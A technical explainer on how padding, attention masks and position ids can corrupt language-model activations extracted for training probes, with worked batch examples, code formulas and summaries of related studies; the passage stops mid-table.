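# Padding, position ids and batch effects when extracting language-model activations for probes

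## What happens to a prompt when it is batched for activation extraction?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text from a language model's internal state as it processes the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Probes began as a research tool and are now also used in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that contributed to the misuse detectors Google runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model has to compute its internal state anyway in order to answer, so only the small classifier is extra.

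Training a probe requires the model's internal state for many labelled prompts. Researchers usually run these prompts through the model in batches because this is much faster than running them one at a time. Prompts in a batch must all have the same length, so software adds dummy tokens to the shorter ones. These tokens can change which part of the internal state ends up in the training data, or the numbers themselves, although in principle they should not affect either. The code can still run and the probe can still train despite these errors.

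### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, one tokenizer splits "VRAM" into "V", "RA" and "M", according to the *Glossary* from Hugging Face, the company behind Transformers, a widely used open-source library for running language models. The model looks up a vector for each token number, called the token's embedding, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers.

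In each layer, an attention step moves information from one token to another, and a feedforward step then works on each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received, so a token keeps one vector that every layer revises. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, call the output of each layer the residual stream, which is the usual place to attach a probe. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation, or a "hidden state" in much of the literature and nearly all of the code.

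Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe on image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings and leave the network as it was. For a yes-or-no label the classifier is one line:

```
p = σ(w · h + b)
```

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ maps the score w · h + b to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for prompts with label 1 and low for prompts with label 0, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The predicted label changes where the score crosses a threshold, usually zero, and a prompt's margin is the distance between its score and that threshold.

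This formula takes one vector, but a prompt has as many activations per layer as it has tokens. A common choice is to use the activation at the last token, as in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), where the last token of each sentence is generally a punctuation mark. Another is to average over the prompt, as Odonnat and colleagues do after dropping the padding. Both methods require knowing which activations belong to the prompt, and that is easy to get wrong when the prompt is in a batch.

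### Three prompts in one batch

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that separates true statements from false ones, and puts these three into a batch:

- Prompt A: "Ice floats."
- Prompt B: "Paris is in France."
- Prompt C: "The Moon is made of green cheese."

If each word and each full stop counts as one token, ignoring the special opening token that some tokenizers add, the prompts have 3, 5 and 8 tokens. A model receives a batch as a single array with one row per prompt. Hugging Face's *LLM Course* points out that this array has to be rectangular, so it can't be built from rows of 3, 5 and 8 tokens.

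The remedy is the pad token, a filler that the tokenizer adds until every row has the same number of columns. That number is the padded width, here 8. The padding side is the side on which the filler goes. With padding on the right, the batch looks like this, with the attention mask (ones for real tokens, zeros for filler) under each prompt:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
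| A | Ice | floats | . | pad | pad | pad | pad | pad |
| A, mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Paris | is | in | France | . | pad | pad | pad |
| B, mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | The | Moon | is | made | of | green | cheese | . |
| C, mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With padding on the left, the same prompts slide over to the other edge:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
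|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pad | pad | pad | pad | pad | Ice | floats | . |
| A, mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | pad | pad | pad | Paris | is | in | France | . |
| B, mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | The | Moon | is | made | of | green | cheese | . |
| C, mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A prompt's true last token is its last non-padding token, which in this example is always the full stop. Left padding puts all three full stops in column 7, while right padding leaves them in columns 2, 4 and 7.

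The number of pad tokens a prompt gets depends on the other prompts in its batch. Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation* describes two common lengths to pad to, the longest sequence in the batch and the longest sequence the model accepts. With the first, prompt A gets five pad tokens here, but would get two in a batch with B alone and none if it ran by itself. Shuffling the dataset can change A's padding. Padding to a fixed length avoids this. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) pads every prompt on the left to 128 tokens and records the activation at the last prompt token at four depths in the model. Prompt A would always get 125 pad tokens in that set-up.

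The model's output has the same grid shape as its input, with a vector at each position. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*, the library returns one array for the embeddings and one for each layer, each with the dimensions batch size, sequence length and vector size. The default GPT-2 configuration has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so the three statements would produce 13 arrays of 3 × 8 × 768. Each layer's array holds 24 vectors, of which a last-token probe uses three. Eight of the 24 belong to pad tokens, because the model computes a vector for every column, and the array doesn't mark which ones they are. If someone averaged all eight columns for prompt A, five of the eight vectors in the average would come from pad tokens.

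### Attention, the mask and position ids

The three full stops are the same token, so they enter the model with the same embedding. A probe at the full stop can tell "Ice floats." from "The Moon is made of green cheese." only by using information that attention has carried there from the other words.

In the attention step the model derives three vectors from each token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the token in column m with the key of the token in column n, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, write the weight as

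```
a(m, n) = exp(q_m · k_n / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_m · k_j / √d)
```

where d is the length of the vectors and j runs over the columns that the token may draw on. In the models that generate text, attention is causal, which means that a token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. "Paris" in prompt B gets information from nothing but itself. The full stop gets it from the entire sentence. This is the main reason why researchers who want one vector per prompt so often take the last.

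The attention mask gives pad tokens a weight of zero in the attention sum. In the right-padded grid, A's pad tokens are in columns 3 to 7, after the full stop, so causal attention already prevents the real tokens from attending to them. In the left-padded grid, they are in columns 0 to 4, before "Ice", where causal attention would allow the real tokens to attend to them and only the mask prevents it.

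Apart from the causal cut-off, nothing in the formula above depends on word order, so models also need a position id for each token, a number that marks its place in the sequence. Tokens in a padded batch can be numbered in two ways. Column positions use the token's column in the array, so the tokens of left-padded prompt A get 5, 6 and 7. Order positions count only the real tokens, starting from zero, so the same tokens get 0, 1 and 2 whichever side the padding is on. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Batch generation with GPT2*, the programmer who added batched generation for that model explains that the library had been using column positions. With two pad tokens followed by three real ones, the real tokens got 2, 3 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The fix was to compute position ids from the attention mask during generation. With right padding, the two methods give every real token the same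 position.

The effect of a position id depends on the model. GPT-2 uses learned absolute position embeddings. It has one trained vector for each of 1,024 positions, and it adds the vector for a token's position id to the token's embedding before the first layer. The token "Ice" therefore enters the first layer as a different vector at position 5 than at position 0.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use rotary embeddings, which Su and colleagues proposed. Inside each attention step, the model rotates every query and key by angles proportional to the token's position id, and it adds nothing to the token's embedding. When the model compares a query with a key, their ids affect the result only through the difference between them, so "Ice" and "floats" are one position apart whether their ids are 0 and 1 or 5 and 6.

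### Why generation pads on the left

Left padding became a habit because of text generation. To continue a prompt, the library predicts the next token from the model's output at the last column and appends it in a new column on the right. For the right-padded prompt A, the last column holds a pad token, so the model would have to continue from a run of five pad tokens, which models are not trained to do. Participants in the PyTorch forum thread *Right vs Left Padding* explain that this is because developers generally pretrain on text cut and packed into segments of equal length, which need no padding. According to Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs*, most language models do not come with a pad token, and users commonly use the end-of-text token instead.

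Right padding can visibly damage a model's output. In an example from Hugging Face's *Text generation*, Mistral-7B continues the prompt "1, 2, 3" in a batch with a longer prompt. The result is "1, 2, 33333333333" with right padding, whereas with left padding the model keeps counting to 6.

Unlike generation, activation extraction doesn't require left padding, because the model runs over the prompt once, no tokens are appended, and the researcher can read any column. Either side works if the rest of the code is written for it. With left padding, one column index works for the whole batch, but the result depends on a correct mask and, in some models, on correct position ids. With right padding, neither affects the real tokens, but each row needs its own column index. Hugging Face's documentation recommends both sides, for different reasons. Its GPT-2 page recommends right padding because the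 model has absolute position embeddings, while its generation guide recommends left padding because the next token is predicted from the last column.

Tokenizers in the Transformers library pad on the right by default, but in 2026 its developers made the text-generation pipeline switch to left padding automatically, according to the code change in SemanticDiff's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*. So a researcher who calls the tokenizer directly may get right padding while a colleague who reuses generation code gets left padding, without either having chosen it.

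### Where extraction can go wrong

Four things can go wrong between this grid and a trained probe. The code can read the wrong column. In the right-padded batch, for example, column 7 holds a full stop for prompt C but filler for A and B. Positions can shift, so that the model processes "Ice floats." as if it began at position 5. Pad tokens can affect the activations of real tokens if somebody leaves out the attention mask and the library treats the filler as text. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) describes this pitfall in the Transformers library. Finally, rounding can differ even when everything else is right because, as Khatri explains, a processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch shape changes.

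## Which column holds the last real token?

The shortest way to select the last token of each prompt in Python is the index −1, which selects the last column. In the right-padded batch of three statements, that is column 7, which holds the full stop of prompt C but only padding for the other two prompts. The probe would therefore train on one activation from the end of a sentence and two from padding.

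With right padding, the number of wrong rows depends on the batch. Only the longest prompt reaches the last column, so in a batch of 16 prompts with 16 different lengths, index −1 is wrong for 15 of them. It is right for all 16 if they have the same length, and for any prompt run alone, because a single prompt needs no padding. A researcher who tries the code on one sentence will get the correct activation and may conclude that the code works.

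### A rule for both padding sides

With left padding, index −1 is correct for every prompt, but code written for right padding can fail. Such code often sums the prompt's attention mask to get the number of real tokens, then subtracts one because columns are numbered from zero. For the three statements this gives columns 2, 4 and 7, which hold the full stops in the right-padded batch. In the left-padded batch, column 2 of prompt A holds a pad token and column 4 of prompt B holds the word "is". For a left-padded prompt of L tokens in a batch of width T, the formula picks a pad token if L is at most half of T, and a real token before the last one if L is more than half of T but less than T.

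A rule that works on both sides is to take the largest column whose mask value is 1. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, uses it to compare GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, whose tokenizers do not all pad on the same side. In code, it takes one multiplication and one maximum per prompt:

```
last = max over columns t of (mask[t] × t)
activation = h[last]
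```

Multiplying the column numbers by the mask sets those of the pad tokens to zero, so the maximum is the column of the last real token. The table shows which token each method picks.

| Method | Padding side | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index −1 | right | pad | pad | . |
| Index −1 | left | . | . | . |
| Mask sum minus one | right | . | . | . |
| Mask sum minus one | left | pad | is | . |
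| Largest column with mask 1 | right | . | . | . |
| Largest column with mask 1 | left | . | . | . |

The result for prompt C is correct in every row because the prompt has no padding, so testing the code only on the longest prompt in a batch won't reveal the error.

### Why a wrong column raises no alarm

Column 7 exists for every prompt and holds a vector of the right size, so the program keeps running. The probe may work too. The attention mask only blocks attention to pad tokens, so pad tokens can still attend to real ones. In the right-padded row for prompt A, the pad token in column 7 comes after "Ice floats." and can attend to all three of its tokens, so its activation carries information about the statement. If the pad token is the end-of-text token, the activation in the first pad column is close to what a researcher would get by deliberately adding an end-of-text token to the prompt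 and reading the activation there, which would be a reasonable design.

A probe can score well at a token with no content of its own. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) corrected a case of this in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a study of how Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, represents the choice between short-term and long-term outcomes. Each prompt joined a question to one of two answers, and the probe had to tell from the activation whether the answer was short-term or long-term. At first they read the last token of the whole prompt. The fixed chat format around the user's message ended with the word "assistant" and a line break, so the probe was reading that line break, which is the same token in every prompt. After they moved to the last token of the answer, accuracy at the best layer rose from about 93% to 99.2%.

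The line break was part of the chat format, not padding, so these figures don't measure a padding error. The mask rule would not have prevented the mistake, because the line break has a mask value of 1. But a pad token after the text is much like the line break, since it is also a fixed token and information about the prompt can reach it only through attention. The 93% accuracy is worrying because it would pass for success in many probing studies. Of the dataset's 600 prompts, 120 were held out for testing. If both accuracies come from those prompts, they correspond to one error and about eight errors.

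The mistake had a larger effect on a steering vector computed from the same activations. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to push its output one way or the other. This one was the difference between the average activation for long-term answers and the average for short-term ones. Correcting the mistake raised the vector's length from 2.62 to 30.30, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the earlier vector "essentially normalized noise".

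This description seems too strong for the activations, since a probe could predict the label from them correctly 93% of the time. The contrast probably arises because the training procedure rescales every dimension of the activations to the same spread before fitting the probe, so even a small difference between the classes is enough if it is consistent. The length of the steering vector, however, depends on the absolute size of that difference. In another experiment in the same study, the model's preference was hard to detect at the marker that closes the user's turn but clearly visible three tokens later, at the word "assistant". The tokens of the chat format can evidently carry considerable information about the message before them.

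### An apparent difference between models

Under causal attention, by contrast, a pad token to the left of the text can draw only on earlier columns, which contain only padding, so its activation should hold no information about the prompt. Even so, Balogh's study shows how the error of reading from this position can be mistaken for a property of the model.

The study concerns sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, ideally with few of them active at once. Balogh measured how much this list changes when one detail of a sentence changes, for instance when a patient receives 8 doses instead of 3. For each pair of sentences the response is

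```
D = ‖z_changed − z_original‖ / ‖z_original‖
```

where z is the list of features. Balogh then summarised how unevenly the responses were spread over a group of pairs, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is zero when every pair gets the same response and approaches one when a single pair gets all of it.

Gemma 2's tokenizer pads on the left, so with a fixed column index the code took activations from a padding position, and the imbalance in Gemma 2 appeared to plateau. When Balogh used the mask rule, Gemma 2 followed the same general pattern as GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5, and Balogh concluded that the plateau was an artifact of the token position. The same index can be right for one tokenizer and wrong for another, so without the correction a reader could easily have mistaken the plateau for a real difference between model families.

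Comparing methods within Gemma would not have exposed the problem. Balogh ran each sentence through the language model once, stored the activations, and used them to train and evaluate every type of autoencoder in the study. This is standard practice because it saves a lot of computation, but a wrong column then affects every method equally, so their results can agree and all be wrong.

### Choosing the token before finding its column

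The mask separates real tokens from padding, but researchers still have to choose which real token to use. In a chat-formatted prompt, the last real token is usually part of the chat format, and some researchers want that token. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses the final non-padding token in three chat models, which is the last token of the prefix that opens the assistant's reply. The model would start generating its answer from there, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed.

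In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) looked for signs that a model can tell it is being tested. They built steering vectors from 204 prompts for models of the Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama 3 families. They needed the activation at a token before the end of the sequence, the closing parenthesis of the selected answer, when the model had just processed the choice. Fixed indices often gave them the activation of a pad token or the end-of-sequence token instead, so they set the index separately for each model.

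An index set by hand for each model works as long as the prompt format stays the same. It is more reliable to find the last real token with the mask and count back from there, or to search the row for a marker. Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the last marker that closes a user's turn and took the token before it. But if the tokenizer pads with the marker token, the last match in a right-padded row is a pad token.

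### When the pad token is also the end token

This overlap is common because users often pad with the end-of-sequence token. Tan and Wang (2024), in *1.5-Pints Technical Report*, call this a common mistake because a model trained this way learns an inaccurate picture of when to stop writing. They explain that people do it anyway because adding a pad token later enlarges the vocabulary, which requires resizing the model's weights to match. Their objection doesn't apply to activation extraction, which doesn't train the language model. Reusing the end token is harmless there as long as the mask comes from the tokenizer, which sets it according to how many padding tokens it added.

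Trouble starts when the code rebuilds the mask by comparing token numbers, with a line such as `mask = (ids != pad_id)`. Suppose each of the three statements ends with a real end token, so that they have 4, 6 and 9 tokens. The right-padded row for prompt A would then look like this:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ice | floats | . | end | end | end | end | end | end |
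| Tokenizer's mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask from comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The end token in column 3 is part of the prompt and the five after it are filler, but all six have the same token id. The comparison therefore masks out all six, and the last column with a mask value of 1 moves from the end token to the full stop. The same happens with left padding, and with prompt C, which has no filler. The selected position moves back by one token in every prompt in the dataset, so the activations look consistent and the probe may work well. But the written description of the method would be wrong, and anyone who repeated the experiment with the tokenizer's mask would read a different token.

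End tokens inside the text cause a different error. In a conversation of 50 tokens with three such tokens in the middle, the comparison leaves 47 ones in the mask. The last column with a mask value of 1 is still 49, but "mask sum minus one" gives 46, even with right padding. If the researcher also passes this mask to the model, the model does not attend to three real tokens, which changes the activations.

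Hugging Face's own text-generation code made this kind of comparison, warning users about right padding whenever the last token of a prompt had the same ID as the pad token. For Qwen3 models this produced false warnings, because the pad token shares its ID, 151643, with a token that can legitimately end a prompt. The code change in SemanticDiff makes the library check the attention mask when there is one.

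### Averages and windows

A probe that uses the average activation of a prompt doesn't need the last column, but it does need to leave out the pad tokens, which fill five of prompt A's eight columns. The correct average uses the mask twice:

```
mean = Σ_t mask[t] · h[t] / Σ_t mask[t]
```

An easy mistake is to apply the mask in the numerator but divide by the padded width. This removes the pad tokens' vectors, but it shrinks prompt A's average to three eighths of its proper size and prompt B's to five eighths, while prompt C's stays the same. The vector's size then depends on the prompt's length relative to the longest prompt in its batch, and a probe may use this if length is related to the label.

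In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trains probes for harmful requests on the average activation over the last eight prompt tokens, and notes that these are the real final tokens because the padding is on the left. With right padding, the last eight columns of a short prompt could all be padding.

Left padding is enough only if every prompt has at least eight tokens. Tsatsos used a set of short questions as raw text, with no chat format and no start token. One of them, "How can I kill a person?", has seven tokens if each word and the question mark count as one. In a batch with longer prompts, a plain slice of the last eight columns would include one pad token for this question unless the code also applied the mask. One pad vector in eight may not matter much, but a three-token prompt like "Ice floats." would have five. The general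 solution is to average over the last eight real tokens, or over all of them if the prompt has fewer.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured how often mistakes of this kind change a prediction. They studied text classifiers, which are trained as a whole to assign a label, rather than probes on a frozen model. But a classifier also has to turn a grid of vectors into one prediction per text, so the same choice of column arises. They tested one classifier based on GPT-2 and one based on BERT, a model in which every token can attend to the whole text. They kept the trained classifiers and 64 texts fixed, changed how the texts were arranged in batches of the same shape, and counted how many predicted labels changed.

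| How the code finds its vector | Classifier | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token, or pooling over real tokens only | both | 0 of 64 |
| Always the last column | BERT | 3 of 64 |
| Average that includes padding | GPT-2 | 28 of 64 |
| Sum that includes padding | GPT-2 | 28 of 64 |
| Always the first column, left against right padding | GPT-2 | 64 of 64 |

The correct methods changed no labels for either classifier. The others changed anywhere from under 5% of labels to all of them, so the damage is hard to predict. Small effects are also easy to miss in testing. If 3 in 64 labels change, a researcher who compares a dozen texts has a better than even chance of seeing no change.

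These figures are rates of changed labels, not losses in accuracy, for a fixed classifier when the batch layout changes. The closest practical case is moving a finished probe from one piece of extraction code to another, for example from a research script that pads on the right to a product that pads on the left. A probe trained and tested with the same faulty code can adapt to the fault, so its accuracy may hardly fall. Kasa and colleagues recommend deriving the last real token's position from the attention mask and leaving padding out of any average. They add that position ids that shift with the padding need a separate correction.

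### Stored positions of words

Many experiments need a token from the middle of a prompt, such as a person's name or the answer to a question. Researchers usually work out its position in advance from the text alone and store the number. In prompt B, "Paris is in France.", the word "France" is token 3, counting from zero. With right padding it is also in column 3. With left padding, three pad tokens push it to column 6, and a probe that reads column 3 gets the activation for "Paris", which contains no information about "France" because it comes earlier in the prompt. Adding the row's first real column (the smallest column whose mask value is 1) to the stored number gives the correct column for both padding sides, since with right padding the first real column is zero.

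A doubled start token causes a similar shift without any padding. Some tokenizers add a start token to every text, and some chat formats already include one, so a program that puts a prompt in the chat format and then tokenizes it with the default settings can produce two. The extra start token moves "France" from token 4 to token 5, and an index stored as 4 then points to "in". The mask doesn't show the error, because it marks both start tokens as real. *Same Evidence, Different Target* avoids the problem by telling the tokenizer not to add special tokens to a prompt that is already in the chat format. A last-token probe still finds the right column when there are two start tokens, but the model is processing a slightly different prompt.

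Published code has contained errors in stored spans. Attention Tracker is a method for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. It measures how much attention the final token pays to the user's instruction, as a share of its attention to the instruction and the document together:

```
focus = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(document))
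```

Both quantities are sums over a span of tokens, so they depend on where the code places the span's boundaries. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found and corrected a tokenization bug in the original code that misplaced the boundaries for some models. The method uses attention weights, but an activation probe that averages over a span could have the same error. Because the bug affected only some models, a check on one model might have missed it.

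Software for serving models to users can also return fewer activations than the researcher expects. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026), which uses a coding model's hidden states to decide which parts of its input to remove, describes two such faults in SGLang. In batches where only some requests asked for hidden states, the list of results was shorter than the batch and the program stopped with an error. The other fault raised no error. SGLang can process a long prompt in chunks, and the original code kept only the final chunk's hidden states. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, for example, it would return hidden states for only the last 1,808 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt. An index of 500 stored for the full prompt would then read token 8,692. The fix was to collect the hidden states from every chunk and join them. This fault would not have affected a last-token probe, because the final chunk always includes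 the end of the prompt.

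## Does left padding shift position ids, and does the shift change activations?

Left padding shifts a prompt's position ids when the software numbers tokens by column. In GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position, the shift changes the activations of the whole prompt, so code can read the correct column and still collect the wrong activation. In models with rotary embeddings, such as Llama and Qwen, the shift cancels out except for rounding error.

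### How the library numbers tokens

In the Transformers library, position ids depend on how the researcher runs the model. The text-generation function, `generate()`, uses the attention mask to number only the real tokens. A direct call to the model, the usual way to extract activations, has typically included padding in the numbering unless the researcher supplies position ids.

According to the Transformers code change *Remove unnecessary `view`s of `position_ids`*, if the caller gives Llama no position ids, the model creates one row of consecutive numbers and uses it for every prompt in the batch. GPT-2 has worked the same way. The attention mask doesn't affect this numbering, so a researcher can pass a correct mask and still get shifted positions.

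OPT, a family of models from Meta, has learned position embeddings like GPT-2's, but a copy of its code on Hugging Face computes positions inside the model, using a running sum of the mask to count real tokens from 0. It then adds 2 because OPT's position table has two extra rows. The three tokens of "Ice floats." therefore use rows 2, 3 and 4 however much padding comes before them. An extraction script that uses left padding and passes no position ids could shift the positions in GPT-2 but not in OPT.

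The running sum gives order positions for any model:

```
position[t] = (mask[0] + mask[1] + ... + mask[t]) − 1
```

Applied to the left-padded batch of three statements, it gives:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, running sum minus one | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B, mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
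| B, running sum minus one | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C, mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, running sum minus one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The pad tokens get −1, which is invalid because ids start at 0 according to Hugging Face's GPT-2 page. Code therefore replaces the −1 with a valid id. `generate()` has used 1, and the line below uses 0. The choice doesn't affect the real tokens, because the mask keeps them from attending to the padding.

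```
position_ids = (mask.cumsum(dim=1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
```

Passing position ids to the model explicitly is safer than relying on the default, which differs between models and may change between library versions.

Prompt A's column positions change with its batch because its padding does. They are 5, 6 and 7 here, but 2, 3 and 4 in a batch with prompt B alone. A test on a single prompt won't show this problem, just as it won't show a wrong column.

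### Why the shift changes GPT-2's activations

GPT-2 adds a position vector p to each token's embedding e before the first layer. If a token would stand at position i without padding, s pad tokens on the left change its starting vector as follows:

```
no padding:                        h = e + p(i)
s pad tokens, column positions:    h = e + p(i + s)
```

"Ice" therefore enters the first layer as e + p(5) instead of e + p(0). The mask can't correct this, because it hides only padding and "Ice" is a real token. Reading the correct column doesn't help either, because its activations were computed from the changed vector. The difference is already visible in the first array the library returns, which holds the embeddings before any layer has run.

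The shift also changes how tokens attend to one another. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the score between the tokens at positions m and n is

```
score(m, n) = (e_m + p_m)ᵀ M (e_n + p_n)
            = e_mᵀ M e_n + e_mᵀ M p_n + p_mᵀ M e_n + p_mᵀ M p_n
```

where M is a matrix that combines the model's query and key weights. Shifting the positions leaves the first of the four terms alone and changes the other three. The changes could in principle add up to zero. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, prove that this happens only for exceptional weights, which random choice would hit with probability zero.

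The proof only rules out an exact cancellation, so a trained model might still have learned position vectors that make the effect small. But there is reason to expect a larger effect, because a left-padded "Ice" at position 5 has no earlier tokens it can attend to. Pretraining generally involves no padding, so although the model was trained on position 5 many times, the token there could nearly always attend to five earlier ones.

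### Why it cancels in rotary models

To rotate a query or key, a rotary model splits it into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and turns that point by an angle proportional to the position id. Each pair has its own speed of rotation. If R(t) is the rotation for position t, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

```
(R(m) q)ᵀ (R(n) k) = qᵀ R(m)ᵀ R(n) k = qᵀ R(n − m) k
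```

The last step holds because undoing a rotation by m and then rotating by n is the same as rotating by n − m. If padding adds s to both positions, the difference becomes (n + s) − (m + s), which is still n − m.

For example, suppose one pair turns by 10 degrees per position and q and k are both the point (1, 0). At positions 0 and 1, the rotated points are at 0 and 10 degrees, and their product is cos 10° = 0.9848. At positions 5 and 6, they are at 50 and 60 degrees, still 10 degrees apart, so the product is the same.

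The same argument extends from one attention score to the activations. Rotary models add no position vector, so the tokens enter the first layer with the same vectors in both runs. The attention scores are the same, so the attention weights are too, and the standard design doesn't rotate the values that attention adds up. The first layer's output is therefore identical in both runs, and by the same reasoning so is the output of every later layer.

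The shift cancels only if the rotation is the last operation on the queries and keys before their dot product. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) proves the cancellation and adds that an arbitrary linear map after the rotation generally breaks it. A new or modified architecture may therefore need its own check, even if its description mentions rotary embeddings.

### Five conditions for padding to make no difference

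Kasa and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general theorem. Take the same text with two different amounts of left padding. In exact arithmetic, the model computes the same result for both if:

1. Everything it derives from positions stays the same when all real tokens move by the same number of places.
2. The mask keeps pad tokens out of attention and out of any averaging.
3. The classifier reads the same real token, or the same set of real tokens, in both runs.
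4. If the program reuses stored results from earlier tokens, it numbers the stored and new tokens on one consistent scale.
5. Nothing else in the computation depends on the column number.

The proof goes layer by layer, so the result also covers the activations that a probe would read. Rotary embeddings meet the first condition. ALiBi, which the BLOOM models use, also meets it, because it lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. Order positions meet it for every model, because padding doesn't change them. A learned position table fails it if the software looks up positions by column.

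The fourth condition matters for a common shortcut. When every prompt in a dataset starts with the same long instruction, a researcher can save time by running the instruction once, storing its keys and values, and then running only the questions in left-padded batches. The padding then falls between the instruction and the question. With column positions, a question with five pad tokens starts five positions too late while the instruction stays where it was, so the distance between them grows by five. Rotary embeddings don't cancel this shift because it doesn't apply to all tokens equally.

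Zhang and colleagues tested such a gap by leaving a stored first part of the prompt at its original positions and starting the rest some positions later. Accuracy changed by up to 44 percentage points with a gap of 64, and the change was statistically significant in 63 of 64 combinations of rotary model and gap size. The running sum avoids the gap if it covers the whole mask, including the 1s for the stored part.

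### Measurements on public models

The same study shifted the position ids of 33 public models pretrained only to predict the next token. Twelve use learned position embeddings (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), sixteen use rotary embeddings and five use ALiBi. The study did not change the models' weights, so its setup is close to training a probe on a frozen model.

In one experiment they ran 512 sequences through eight of the models, first with normal position ids and then with every id raised by 16, 64 or 256. The sequences were puzzle solutions, strings of brackets and Python files, each 512 tokens long. In the four models with learned embeddings:

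- the largest change in a first-layer attention score was between 0.42 and 1.19 times the largest score itself;
- the most likely next token changed at between 14% and 87% of positions;
- the log-probability of the actual text fell by between 0.20 and 6.77 nats per token, which means that the model gave the correct next token between 1.2 and about 870 times less probability on (geometric) average.

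In the four rotary models, at most 0.038% of the top predictions changed, and all of those were near-ties. Attention scores changed slightly in fp32. Repeating the runs in a 64-bit format reduced the largest change to about four parts in a trillion, so the fp32 changes were rounding error.

Another experiment used left padding directly. Each of the 33 models answered 3,000 short questions, such as copying a list of words or adding two numbers, with the padding included in the position count. With 256 pad tokens, the models with learned position embeddings lost 13 to 52 points of accuracy. The accuracy of the 21 rotary and ALiBi models changed by at most 0.03 points in fp32. Across the padding test and three similar kinds of shift, 40 of their 948,000 answers changed.

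OPT was among the models that lost accuracy. Its usual code prevents left padding from shifting position ids by counting only real tokens, but OPT is as sensitive as GPT-2 when given column positions, which also count padding.

A batch of short statements wouldn't produce a shift as large as 256, but much smaller shifts can also hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on a number puzzle. A shift of 16 partway through the solution cut the success rate of the model with learned position embeddings from 53% to about 13%. The shift changed none of the rotary model's outcomes on 2,128 problems. The two models also differed in depth and training data, so the difference between their results is weaker evidence than the first model's drop.

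*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that GPT-2's top prediction stayed the same under moderate position shifts, although this stability was weaker than in rotary models. The tests used short sentences such as "The capital of France is", where one continuation is much more likely than the rest. A confident prediction can stay the same even when the activations behind it change considerably, so this result is compatible with shifts changing activations and is poor evidence that a probe's input is unchanged.

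### Classifiers with different padded widths

The largest study of how padding affects predicted labels is by Kasa and colleagues. They trained 180 text classifiers from scratch, using four designs based on BERT or GPT-2, three model sizes, three random seeds and five datasets covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. They then ran each text twice, with its batch padded first to a fixed length and then to the length of its longest text. The weights and the texts in the batch stayed the same.

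The GPT-2 classifiers used left padding and took position ids from column numbers, so padding shifted the positions of real tokens. About one in five of their predicted labels changed. The BERT classifiers used right padding, which does not shift real tokens, and none of their predicted labels changed. Kasa and colleagues also fine-tuned three pretrained models on the same tasks.

| Classifier | Padding | Position embeddings | Labels changed |
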